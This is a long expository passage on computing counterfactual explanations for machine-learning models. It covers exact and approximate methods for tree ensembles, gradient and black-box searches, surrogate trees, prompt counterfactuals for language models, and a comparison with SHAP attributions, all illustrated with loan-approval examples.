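Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, studied the problem from an attacker's point of view. A spammer wants the smallest change that gets a message past a filter, which is mathematically the same as finding the nearest counterfactual. They proved that even deciding whether any input gets the other prediction is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

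The proof turns a logical puzzle called 3-SAT into a tree ensemble. The puzzle is to decide whether the statements A, B, C and so on can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or not B or C", holds. Each statement becomes a feature, with a value above 0.5 meaning "true", and each clause becomes a small tree. If there are 13 clauses, each tree outputs 1 when its clause holds and −13 when it does not. The total is 13 if every clause holds, and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any clause fails. Anyone who could quickly find an input with a positive total could therefore quickly solve the puzzle.

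Finding an approximate answer may be no easier. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) survey results for different models and list single decision trees among the easy cases and sums of trees among the hard ones. They also prove that, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, no fast algorithm for sums of trees with yes-or-no features can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best one, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the model. The theorem is about a quantity that combines the size of the change with the squared gap between the model's output and the requested one, not about distance alone. They leave the question of approximation open for numerical features.

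Both results concern the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues note that ordinarily trained ensembles may be easy in practice, since they aren't trained to encode logical puzzles. A bank can also always find a valid counterfactual by looking up someone its model approves, but it can't count on a quick method that always finds the nearest one. Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers should often settle for a reasonably good counterfactual, but add that some applications may need exact ones, which could rule out certain kinds of model. Experiments with exact solvers suggest that few applications will have to choose between tree ensembles and exact counterfactuals.

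### Repairing one tree at a time

The search that led to a change of 1.4 for Ana is an example of feature tweaking, which Tolomei and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking* (2017). They tested it on online ads. A random forest classified each ad as low or high quality, and the program suggested how to turn a low-quality ad into a high-quality one.

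In the method described in *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), the program first lists every leaf, in every tree, that predicts the desired class. For each leaf, it moves the instance to the nearest point in the leaf's box, using the same median rule as for a single tree. It then runs all the altered instances through the whole ensemble and, among those that get the desired prediction, returns the one that required the smallest change.

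Sometimes no move into a single approving leaf changes the forest's decision. Suppose T2 approved anyone with more than 5 years in the job and ignored income and debt. Each of the three trees would then test a different feature, so moving Ana into any one approving leaf would win only one vote, and feature tweaking would find no counterfactual. Yet raising her income above 40 and adding a little over two years in her job would win two votes at a cost of 0.8. In a forest of 100 trees, an applicant who has lost by 70 votes to 30 needs 21 trees to change their votes. Moving into an approving leaf of one tree is enough only if the same change also flips the votes of 20 others.

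Feature tweaking often fails to find a valid counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) ran it on forests of 100 trees of depth 5, with 1,000 instances from each of five datasets. Its failure rate ranged from 41% to 93%, depending on the dataset.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada later proposed a method that avoids such failures. Their program runs all the training records through the ensemble and notes which box each one falls in. A box is an overlap of leaves, like those in the table. The program then searches only the boxes that contain records. There are at most as many of these as there are records, and the search succeeds as long as one record has the desired prediction. However, it may miss the nearest box. If no past applicant had an income between 40 and 50 and a debt ratio of at most 25%, the program would miss Ana's best option.

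In Khouna and colleagues' experiment, this method always found a counterfactual and handled 1,000 instances in 0.5 to 24 seconds, but the average distance was 1.1 to 3.4 times the smallest possible. A 2025 method by Zhang and Zhong, which combines these boxes with an improved form of feature tweaking, reduced this to between 1.0 and 2.3 times.

### Smoothing the splits

Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the inputs slightly in the direction that improves the result fastest. This doesn't work on trees, because the slope of their output is zero between jumps. Raising Ana's income from 36 to 37 changes no votes, but at 40 the output changes abruptly.

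Lucic, Haned and colleagues (2019), in *FOCUS*, solved this by replacing each split with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1. For a test of whether feature *x* is above the threshold *θ*, the smoothed answer is

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*σ*(*x* − *θ*)))

where *σ* sets how steep the curve is. A leaf's weight is the product of the smoothed answers along its path, and a tree's output is the weighted average of its leaves.

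In the same units as before, with *σ* at 5, Ana's smoothed vote from T1 is 0.12. Raising her income by 1 thousand lifts it to 0.18, so the search now has a slope to follow. Her vote from T3 is 0.08 and rises as her debt falls. Her vote from T2 is below 0.001 and hardly changes, because her income is so far from 50. The search therefore starts by raising her income and lowering her debt together. This moves her toward the best joint change, which a program that repairs one tree at a time would miss.

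The program minimises the smoothed probability of the original prediction plus a weighted distance from the original instance. The probability term counts only while the original ensemble still makes that prediction. The altered instance therefore moves away until the prediction changes, and then it moves back towards the original to reduce the distance. Because the program checks every candidate against the original ensemble, the smoothing can't produce a false explanation, but it can lead to one that is further from the original instance than necessary.

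The steepness is hard to choose. A gentle curve imitates the tree poorly. With *σ* at 50, the imitation is close, but Ana's smoothed vote from T1 is about two billionths and the slope is almost zero again. Lucic and colleagues tuned the steepness and three other settings for each dataset and model, choosing only among combinations that produced a counterfactual for every instance.

Lucic and colleagues compared FOCUS with feature tweaking in 36 settings, combining four datasets, three kinds of model and three distance measures. FOCUS had the smaller average distance in 20 settings and feature tweaking in 8, and the difference was not statistically significant in the other 8. FOCUS usually did better on forests and boosted trees, and feature tweaking on single trees. When the distance was the plain sum of the changes, as in Ana's case, neither was clearly better. FOCUS's main advantage is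 therefore that it reliably finds a counterfactual. The comparison does not show how far FOCUS's counterfactuals are from the nearest ones. It also covers only numerical features, because Lucic and colleagues removed the categorical ones from their data.

### Exact answers from integer programming

An integer program is the problem of minimizing a sum, subject to linear constraints, when some of the variables must be whole numbers. By one estimate, improvements in general-purpose solvers have reduced the computing effort for the same problem by a factor of 10¹¹.

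Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search for the nearest counterfactual in this form, with one yes-or-no variable for each threshold and one variable for each leaf. Ana's three trees need four threshold variables, such as "income at most 40" and "income at most 50", and seven leaf variables. One constraint ensures that an income of at most 40 also counts as at most 50. Others select exactly one leaf in each tree, consistent with the threshold variables, and a final one requires enough votes to change the prediction. The distance is a sum over the threshold variables. Raising Ana's income past 40 adds 0.4, raising it past 50 adds another 1.0, and lowering her debt ratio to 25% adds 0.5.

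Cui and colleagues (2015) also used integer programming, but to explain predictions rather than attack models. DACE, a 2020 method by Kanamori and colleagues, added a penalty for counterfactuals that are outliers in the data. Both methods use a yes-or-no variable for every interval of every feature and for every leaf, so the programs become very large. Lucic and colleagues could run DACE on only 6 of their 12 models, partly because they used the free version of a commercial solver, which limits problem size.

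*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) introduced a much more compact form, called OCEAN. A tree of depth 5 can have 32 leaves, but five left-or-right choices, one per level, can pick out any of them. OCEAN therefore has one yes-or-no *branch variable* per level of each tree, or 500 for a forest of 100 such trees. Further variables trace the counterfactual's route from the top of each tree to a single leaf.

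The branch variables alone would allow contradictions. The solver could send Ana left at T1, as if her income were at most 40, and right at T2, as if it were above 50. A second set, the *consistency variables*, prevents this. They record which thresholds each feature has passed, so a feature can't pass a higher threshold without passing all the lower ones. They don't have to be whole numbers, which keeps the problem manageable. For a forest trained on census data, the constraints had 163,605 non-zero terms in Cui and colleagues' program and 18,330 in OCEAN. With trees of depth 8, the figures were about 3.2 million and 128,000, respectively.

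The solver first lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the distance to any real counterfactual. It then fixes one variable at 0 or 1, recalculates the limit and repeats, dropping any branch whose limit is greater than the distance to the best counterfactual found so far. When no branches remain, the best counterfactual found is guaranteed to be the nearest.

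Parmentier and Vidal tested OCEAN on eight datasets, using a forest of 100 trees of depth 5 and 20 instances for each dataset. They measured distance as the plain sum of the changes. The times are averages per instance.

| Data | Feature tweaking: distance as a multiple of the smallest | Feature tweaking: seconds | Cui and colleagues: seconds | OCEAN: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 15.9 | 3.0 | 28.4 | 1.2 |
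| Credit card default | 10.2 | 29.4 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Criminal defendants | 4.5 | 22.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| German credit | 4.8 | 16.3 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Online news | 31.7 | 10.1 | over 900 | 3.0 |
| Phishing | 1.4 | 11.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Spam | none found | – | over 900 | 2.7 |
| Students | none found | – | 69.6 | 1.1 |

OCEAN always found the nearest counterfactual, and it was faster than feature tweaking in every case where feature tweaking found one. When Parmentier and Vidal increased the forests to 500 trees, OCEAN still finished within two minutes in the most difficult case, while Cui and colleagues' program ran for more than five hours without finishing.

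The multiples can mislead, because a multiple of a very small distance may itself be small. In another experiment in the same paper, the nearest counterfactuals for the news data were only about 0.01 away, on a scale where each numerical feature runs from 0 to 1, so those found by feature tweaking may have been many times farther away than necessary but only by a modest distance. The multiples also vary between experiments. On the records of criminal defendants, Khouna and colleagues found that feature tweaking was as good as optimal when it succeeded but failed for 41% of instances. They used a different implementation, but both groups agree that the method is unreliable on forests of this size.

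Parmentier and Vidal argue that exact counterfactuals should gradually become a requirement for transparency. Their best argument is that exact counterfactuals are fairer. The nearest counterfactual depends only on the model, the distance measure and the restrictions, whereas a shortcut can treat Ana worse than Ben for no reason either could discover.

### Other exact solvers

In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) introduced an alternative to integer programming based on constraint programming, which works by ruling out values. It represents Ana's income by the number of its interval: 0 for at most 40, 1 for 40 to 50 and 2 for above 50. This loses nothing, because the trees treat all incomes within an interval alike. If the solver tries T2's approving leaf, income must be in interval 2, which determines T1's vote.

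Raevskaya and Lehtonen (2025) translated the search into logical clauses for a satisfiability solver, a tool built for problems like 3-SAT. Some clauses must hold, and breaking any of the others incurs the penalty assigned to the corresponding change. This approach suits hard voting, because a condition like "at least two of these three" is easy to write as clauses, while adding up graded scores takes many more of them.

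*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* compares these approaches on ten datasets, with 250 searches for each type of ensemble on each dataset. For hard-voting forests of 100 trees of depth 5, the satisfiability method solved the most cases in the least time. For soft-voting forests and boosted trees, the satisfiability method was slow and constraint programming did best. On the soft-voting forests, median times across datasets ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds for constraint programming and from 5.8 to 62 seconds for OCEAN. These times include setting up the problem, which earlier papers usually left out. Without set-up, the two methods were about equally fast, so OCEAN remains a reasonable choice for a bank that sets up the problem once and then explains many decisions.

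Constraint programming also scaled better than OCEAN for soft-voting forests and boosted trees as the ensembles grew to 500 trees or to a depth of 8. If stopped early, both methods return the best counterfactual found so far and a limit on how much closer another one could be. Constraint programming usually reached a good counterfactual sooner. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), ranks the three approaches the same way, in almost the same words, so it adds little independent support.

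### Building the regions

A program can construct the overlapping boxes directly, without a general solver, as long as it avoids constructing most of them. Blanchart (2021), in *An exact counterfactual-example-based approach to tree-ensemble models interpretability*, does this one feature at a time. The program cuts the first feature into intervals wherever a leaf begins or ends and records which leaves remain possible in each interval. It then cuts each interval by the second feature, and so on through the remaining features.

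For Ana, the program begins with incomes of at most 40, the interval that contains her current income, and finds no debt ratio that leads to approval. It moves to the next interval, 40 to 50, at a cost of 0.4, and finds approval at a debt ratio of 25%, for a total cost of 0.9. The interval above 50 has a cost of 1.4 before any change in debt, and further changes can only add to that, so the program skips it. It also drops any box in which no remaining leaf favours the desired prediction. With these two rules, the number of boxes tends to level off and then fall as the program adds features, although it could in theory grow exponentially.

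Blanchart applied the method to a boosted model of credit decisions with 250 trees of depth 8. He also compared it with FOCUS on misclassified images of digits, using boosted models of 200 trees that used 50 features computed from each image. The exact counterfactuals were about half as far from the original as those of FOCUS, and they changed between 2 and 3 features on average, compared with 11 to 21 for FOCUS.

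The method also works for boosted models that predict a number. For a house with an estimated price of $195,832, Blanchart looked for the smallest change that would raise the estimate to at least $203,382. The answer included a new roof material, 1.5 square feet more of open porch, and a basement with 601.5 finished and 475 unfinished square feet. The original basement had 585 square feet in all, so it would have had to grow by more than 80%. This is the nearest counterfactual, but the method treats the finished and unfinished areas as unrelated.

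All these exact methods start from scratch for each person. *Counterfactual Maps* describes a way to do most of the work once. The program converts the whole forest into a single set of boxes that don't overlap and that reproduce its predictions exactly. It then groups nearby boxes inside larger ones, and those inside larger ones still. To explain a decision, it measures the distance to the large boxes first and opens only those that could contain a closer counterfactual than the best found so far. This is the same leaf-by-leaf search used for a single tree, with an index that lets the program skip most of the leaves.

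For forests of 100 trees of depth 5, each search took between about 1 and 45 milliseconds on average, while OCEAN took between 0.6 and 43 seconds. Building the map took less than a second for two of the five datasets and between two and ten minutes for the others, so it saves time overall only if enough decisions need explaining. That takes about 500 explanations on the breast tumour data, but only 11 on the data where OCEAN needed 43 seconds per instance.

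Larger forests mainly increase the time needed to build the map. With 1,000 trees of depth 10 on the tumour data, building it took 6,633 seconds, but each search still took only 34 milliseconds. Khouna and colleagues added a version that stops after a million boxes and leaves part of the map blank. If the nearest known box with the desired prediction is at least as close as the nearest blank area, the counterfactual is certain to be optimal. If not, its distance exceeds the optimum by at most the difference between those two distances. This version built its map in 180 seconds, and every counterfactual it returned in the experiments was provably the nearest.

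An exact explanation from a forest of 1,000 trees is therefore possible in a fraction of a second, at least on the datasets in that study. Those datasets did not include the news and spam data, which have 47 and 57 features, and the number of boxes can grow very quickly with more features. For the news and spam data, constraint programming found the nearest counterfactual in median times of 6 and 12 seconds with 100 trees of depth 5. Constraint programming also works without a map, which a bank would have to rebuild every time it retrained its forest.

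## Models that have no visible thresholds

A program searching for a counterfactual can use the split points in a tree or forest to find where the prediction can change. A neural network has no split points. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up, passes the sums through a curve and repeats this over several layers, so a slightly higher income usually changes the score slightly. The program can instead follow the slope of that score or try many altered instances. It can also train a small tree to imitate the network and use that tree's thresholds.

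### Following the slope

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights until its predictions fit the past records. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the inputs instead. Their program looks for the altered instance *x′* that minimises

*λ* · (*f(x′)* − *y′*)² + *d(x, x′)*

The first term is the squared gap between the model's output for the altered instance and the desired output *y′*. The second is the distance from the original instance. The number *λ* sets how much the gap counts against the distance. The distance is

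*d(x, x′)* = Σ |*xⱼ* − *x′ⱼ*| / MAD*ⱼ*

where MAD*ⱼ* is the median absolute deviation of feature *j*. To compute it for incomes of 20, 28, 35, 45 and 90 thousand, take the median, 35, and list how far each income is from it: 15, 7, 0, 10 and 55. The median of these gaps is 10, so a change of 10 thousand counts as one unit. If the top earner made 900 thousand instead of 90, the unit would still be 10. Because the formula adds up absolute changes, it also tends to leave most features alone.

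Suppose the bank now uses a smooth model and approves applicants who score at least 0.5. Ana, with an income of 36,000 and a debt ratio of 30%, scores 0.42. Near her application, the score rises by 0.02 for each extra thousand of income and falls by 0.01 for each extra point of debt ratio. If 10,000 of income and 10 points of debt ratio each count as one unit, reaching 0.5 takes a change of 0.4 units in income or 0.8 units in debt ratio, so the search changes only her income. With *λ* at 10, it changes nothing, because any change would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty for missing 0.5. With *λ* at 100, it stops at an income of 38,750 and a score of 0.475. With *λ* at 1,000, it stops at an income of 39,875 and a score of 0.4975.

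The result always falls a little short of the target. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising *λ* each time, until the output is close enough. A bank that needs a valid counterfactual can aim slightly above 0.5. The search can also get stuck where every small step makes the solution worse, even though a better one lies further away. To reduce this risk, Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result.

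Russell (2019), who had helped to devise this method, criticised it in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*. A large *λ* gives the function being minimised a deep, narrow valley along the boundary between the two predictions, where standard optimisers are unstable. The method also needs a differentiable model, which is why FOCUS had to smooth its trees first.

#### The law-school example

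Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicts first-year law school grades from a student's race, entrance test score and earlier grade average. A prediction of 0 means an average student. For five students, they asked what would have given a prediction of 0.

| Student | Recorded as black | Test score | Grade average | Prediction | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
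| 1 | no | 39.0 | 3.1 | 0.17 | test score 34.0 |
| 2 | no | 48.0 | 3.7 | 0.54 | test score 32.4 |
| 3 | yes | 28.0 | 3.3 | −0.77 | test score 33.5, and white |
| 4 | yes | 28.5 | 2.4 | −0.83 | test score 35.8, and white |
| 5 | no | 18.3 | 2.7 | −0.57 | test score 34.9 |

The counterfactuals for the two black students are evidence that the network's predictions depend on race, which the law often protects.

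An early version of the paper shows how much the counterfactuals depend on how distance is measured. With unscaled Euclidean distance, a student with a test score of 36 and a grade average of 3.9 got a counterfactual with a test score of 38.2 and an average of 1.2. Grade averages span a much narrower range than test scores, so this large drop in grades counted as a small change. When Wachter and colleagues divided each change by the feature's standard deviation, the same student's counterfactual had a test score of 32.3 and an average of 3.8.

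The data record race as 0 or 1, but the search treated it as an ordinary number and once arrived at 2.02. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the closer counterfactual. This becomes impractical with many categories. Russell estimates that one set of home-loan records would need about 4 million runs.

He also notes that the median absolute deviation of any yes-or-no feature is zero, so the formula would divide by zero, and he substitutes a scaled standard deviation. A more serious objection is that the racial bias appeared only in the explanations for black students. Because they made up 6% of the records, the formula counted a change of race as a large change. If the bias had been slightly weaker, the search might always have changed the test score instead.

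For linear models, which add up weighted features, Russell uses an integer-programming solver to find several different counterfactuals. He trained such a model on the law-school data. It rated student 1 above average, and the solver found three changes that would have made the rating below average: a test score of 33.9, a grade average of 2.5, or being black. The third could reveal the model's bias to a white student too.

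On images, following the slope produces an adversarial example, a picture that looks unchanged to people but gets a different label. The search changes many pixels by tiny amounts and ends up slightly outside the set of realistic pictures. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals were not yet reliable explanations for images. Later methods use generative models to keep the search among realistic cases.

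### Trying altered instances

A bank that buys its credit model from another company may be able to run the model but not look inside it. The bank can still search for counterfactuals by changing the inputs and checking the outputs. *Explainable bank failure prediction models* (2024), which mentions more than 120 methods for generating counterfactuals, describes a very simple one called WhatIf. WhatIf searches other recorded cases for the nearest one with the desired prediction. The result is a real case, but it may be far from the one being explained, as it often was when Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada searched real records.

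*Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* (Dandl, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, MOC, that generates new cases instead. It scores each one by how far its prediction is from the desired range, its Gower distance from the original, the number of features changed, and, as a proxy for plausibility, its Gower distance from the nearest case in the data. Other methods usually combine such scores into a weighted sum, but it is hard to know in advance how much added plausibility would justify changing one more feature.

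MOC therefore keeps a candidate unless another is at least as good on all four scores and better on at least one. Suppose Ana could get the loan with 4 thousand more income, or with 2 thousand more and a debt ratio 4 points lower. The first change is smaller and affects fewer features. But if a past applicant looked almost exactly like the second candidate, the second is more plausible, so MOC keeps both.

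The program finds its candidates with a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It starts with altered copies of the original instance, in which the features that most affect this person's prediction are the most likely to differ. It then mixes the features of pairs of candidates, makes random changes and occasionally sets a feature back to its original value to keep the number of changes small. The best candidates form the next generation. Among similarly good ones, the program selects those that differ most from the rest. Users can forbid changes to features such as country of birth.

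Dandl and colleagues demonstrated MOC on German credit records. A 22-year-old woman wanted to borrow 5,951 marks over 48 months to buy a radio or television, and the model gave her a probability of 0.41 of being a good credit risk. MOC returned 136 candidates, but only 82 of them reached the required 0.5. The other 54 were included because they did better on some other score, so a bank has to remove them before giving anyone advice. All 82 changed the length of the loan, and 86% changed the amount. No counterfactual had a longer or larger loan than the original. The model's accuracy was only 64%, so these results are better evidence about the model than about who repays loans.

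When a search uses only a model's outputs, any counterfactual it returns is easy to check, but a closer one may lie between the instances it tried. More computing time makes such a miss less likely but never rules it out, because finitely many trials can't determine how an unknown model behaves on all other instances.

Some methods offer guarantees for models other than trees. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) describes MACE, which repeatedly halves the range in which the distance to the nearest counterfactual can lie. It ends with a counterfactual and a slightly smaller distance within which there is provably none. MACE must first translate the model into logical formulas, so it works for many kinds of model but not for one whose workings are secret.

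### Thresholds from a surrogate tree

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called LORE, which trains a small decision tree to imitate the model near one person. The tree gives general rules, which a list of altered instances doesn't. LORE also needs only the model's outputs.

LORE starts with copies of the original instance and uses a genetic algorithm to breed two populations of 500 nearby cases, one with the same prediction as the original and one with the opposite prediction. Each case gets one point if it has the prediction its population is meant to have, plus one minus its distance from the original, and loses a point if it is an exact copy. A case at a distance of 0.1 therefore scores 1.9 with the intended prediction and 0.9 without it. After ten generations, most cases are close to the original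 and many lie near the boundary between the two predictions. LORE then trains a decision tree on all 1,000 cases, labelled with the model's predictions.

In one example, the model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. His path through the surrogate tree gives the rule for the decision: refuse clerks aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900. Four other paths lead to approval. He fails one condition on two of them and two conditions on the other two. LORE keeps only the paths with the fewest failed conditions, which show that he would have got the loan with an income above 900 or a job in the category "other". Like Sokol and Flach's method for ordinary trees, LORE counts conditions and ignores how large each change is.

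A small tree can be accurate enough to be useful when it only has to match a model's predictions for cases near one person. Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE, which builds such trees, with a single surrogate tree for all the people in the test set. On German credit data, the single tree matched the models' predictions with a score of 0.571 out of 1, and LORE's trees scored 0.988. LORE's trees were also about one level shallower on average.

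#### True of the surrogate

LORE's rules describe the surrogate tree, but the applicant wants to know about the model. Guidotti and colleagues measured how much the two differed on three datasets, using neural networks, random forests and support vector machines as the models.

| What they compared | Agreement between tree and model |
|---|---|
| Generated cases used to train the tree | 0.993 |
| The original instance | 0.962 |
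| Generated cases covered by the counterfactual rules | 0.756 |
| Counterfactuals built from those rules | 0.588 |

The last figure is the one that matters to a refused applicant. It means that the model did not give the promised prediction for about 41% of the counterfactuals. LORE still did better than the four simpler ways of generating cases that Guidotti and colleagues tried, which scored between 0.349 and 0.501. The 0.993 was measured on the cases that the tree was trained to fit, so it is of little use to the applicant.

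The gap probably arises because LORE places each counterfactual just past a threshold, where a small error matters most. Suppose the model starts approving Ana at an income of 40,500. If the nearest generated cases have incomes of 39,600 and 40,600, the tree splits halfway between them, at 40,100. The tree then approves a counterfactual with an income of 40,101, but the model refuses it.

Running each counterfactual through the model catches such errors. If one fails, the program can move it further past the threshold and try again. A counterfactual that passes is valid even if the surrogate is poor. A rule is harder to check, because "approve anyone with an income above 40,100 and a debt ratio of at most 35%" covers countless applicants, and testing one doesn't show whether the model would approve the others.

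Because the breeding is random, the same person can also get different explanations from different runs. Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE ten times for each instance and measured the overlap between the features in the decision rules, where 1 means identical sets. For neural networks, the average overlap was 0.69 on the German credit data, 0.81 on census records and 0.83 on records of criminal defendants.

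Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, tried to avoid this instability and having to train a new tree for every person. Their method, ILLUME, trains a neural network that gives each person a set of weights, which turn the original features into a few new ones. A single surrogate, such as a decision tree, then predicts the model's decisions for everyone from the new features. Because each new feature is a weighted sum of the old ones, ILLUME can translate the tree's tests back into tests on income and debt. They report that ILLUME's feature attributions and decision rules were more accurate, more stable and faster to compute than those of existing methods.

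The translated tests resemble the splits of an oblique tree, except that each person has different weights. If Ana's application changed, her weights would change too, so a counterfactual computed from her current weights is only approximate. ILLUME's counterfactuals therefore need to be checked against the model, as LORE's do.

### Changing a prompt

Martens and Provost explained a web page's classification by finding words whose removal would change that classification. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) extend this idea to language models, which write text instead of choosing a class. They ask which parts of a prompt make the model's answers toxic or politically slanted, for example.

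When a language model writes an essay, there is no obvious "other prediction" to look for. Goethals and colleagues add a second program that classifies the model's answer, and treat the two programs as one system that takes a prompt and returns a toxicity score. The explanation is therefore about both programs. If the classifier mistakes sarcasm for abuse, the explanation will point to whatever in the prompt led to the sarcasm.

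They also have to decide what counts as a change. Deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, so they mostly replace words with underscores to mark where the words were. For longer prompts, they treat whole sentences as the units. A company could instead use entire documents or sections of its policies.

The same prompt can produce a different answer each time, so a counterfactual has to describe a change in how often a kind of answer occurs, not a change in a single answer. Suppose a prompt leads to toxic answers in 60 of 100 runs, and masking two words reduces this to 5. Those two words are a reasonable explanation, even though the masked prompt still sometimes gets a toxic answer. Goethals and colleagues produced such explanations for political leaning, toxicity and sentiment. They suggest using the explanations to rewrite problematic prompts and to help testers who try to provoke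 bad answers.

### Asking a language model about itself

A language model can also state a counterfactual for its own prediction in plain English. A doctor might ask one why it rated a patient's risk of heart disease as high and be told that it would have predicted low risk at a blood pressure of 110. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such statements are true.

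Mayne and colleagues built three small datasets, each containing every combination of values for two to four features, with between 1,600 and 1,936 cases per dataset. They asked seven language models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Because each model classified every case, the researchers knew the nearest counterfactual for each one. They then asked the model to change a case so that its prediction would flip, and submitted the changed case in a new conversation to check whether it did.

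When the request didn't specify the size of the change, the counterfactuals were nearly always valid, but the changes were far too large. OpenAI's o3 achieved 100% validity on all three datasets. For houses it had priced below $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such a house would certainly be expensive, but the answer doesn't help anyone find where the model's prediction changes.

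Mayne and colleagues then asked the models for the smallest change that would alter their predictions. On the income data, average validity across the seven models fell from 97% to 36%, because the changes were now often too small. The results for o3 show both errors. "Excess distance" is how much farther a valid counterfactual is from the original than the nearest valid one is, as a share of the greatest distance in the data.

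| Data | Excess distance, any change | Exactly the nearest, any change | Excess distance, smallest change | Exactly the nearest, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 4% | 0.02 | 26% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0% | 0.01 | 24% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0% | 0.02 | 18% |

The excess distances in the fourth column are small, but they exclude the majority of answers, which were invalid. No model found the exact nearest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

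Mayne and colleagues checked several possible causes. Poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, since o3 correctly picked the nearest of four cases in all 1,000 trials of a separate test. Unstable predictions aren't the explanation either, since 91% of Llama 3.3's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question.

A more likely cause appeared in the written reasoning of one of the DeepSeek models. In the 30 samples that Mayne and colleagues read, the model compared distances correctly but treated the prediction as coming from another model that it couldn't examine, and never tried to predict its own answer. Instructions to do so at each step raised validity on the house data only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting how it would behave in a separate conversation.

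All seven models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The more capable models in the group did not do clearly better, and neither did those that reason at length before answering. A user can test a model's proposed counterfactual, rather than rely on the model's self-knowledge, by entering the altered case in a new conversation and then trying smaller or larger changes depending on the result.

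## How counterfactuals differ from feature attributions

The main alternative to a counterfactual explanation is a *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. The best-known tool for computing attributions is SHAP. The paper that introduced it had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025, according to a count quoted in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). Another popular tool, LIME, makes altered copies of an instance, fits a linear model to the original model's predictions for them, and reports the linear model's coefficients as feature importances.

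### Dividing up Ben's refusal

SHAP approximates the *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Here the features are the members. They share out the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a *baseline*, such as an approved applicant. The Shapley value of feature *j* is

*φⱼ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

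where *n* is the number of features and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *j*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when feature *j* also takes the applicant's value. The first bracket is a weight. If the features switch to the applicant's values one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly those in *S* switch before *j*.

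Ben has an income of 36, a debt ratio of 38% and 3 years in his job. Suppose the bank compares him with an approved applicant who has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 15% and 8 years in the job. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. Each of the three features can take either Ben's value or the other applicant's, so there are eight combinations to run through the loan tree.

| Features with Ben's values | Income | Debt ratio | Years in job | Output |
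|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 15% | 8 | 1 |
| income | 36 | 15% | 8 | 1 |
| debt ratio | 50 | 38% | 8 | 0 |
| years | 50 | 15% | 3 | 1 |
| income, debt ratio | 36 | 38% | 8 | 0 |
| income, years | 36 | 15% | 3 | 0 |
| debt ratio, years | 50 | 38% | 3 | 0 |
| all three | 36 | 38% | 3 | 0 |

Ben's debt ratio turns approval into refusal when it switches first (weight 1/3), after income alone (1/6) or after years in the job alone (1/6). It changes nothing when it switches last, because the output is already 0. Its Shapley value is therefore −1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 = −2/3. Switching his income changes the output only when it comes after years in the job alone, and switching his years in the job does so only after income alone, so each gets −1/6. The three values add up to −1, the difference between Ben's output and the approved applicant's.

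Ben might conclude that he should pay off his debts, but no change to his debt ratio alone would have got him the loan. His nearest counterfactual combines a debt ratio of at most 35% with an income above 40.

Ana has the same income and years as Ben but a debt ratio of 30%. Her scores are −2/3 for income and −1/6 for each of the other two features, and changing her income alone is enough to change the prediction. Ben's top feature also scores −2/3, but changing it alone is not enough, so you can't tell from the scores whether changing the top feature will work.

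### Baselines and distances

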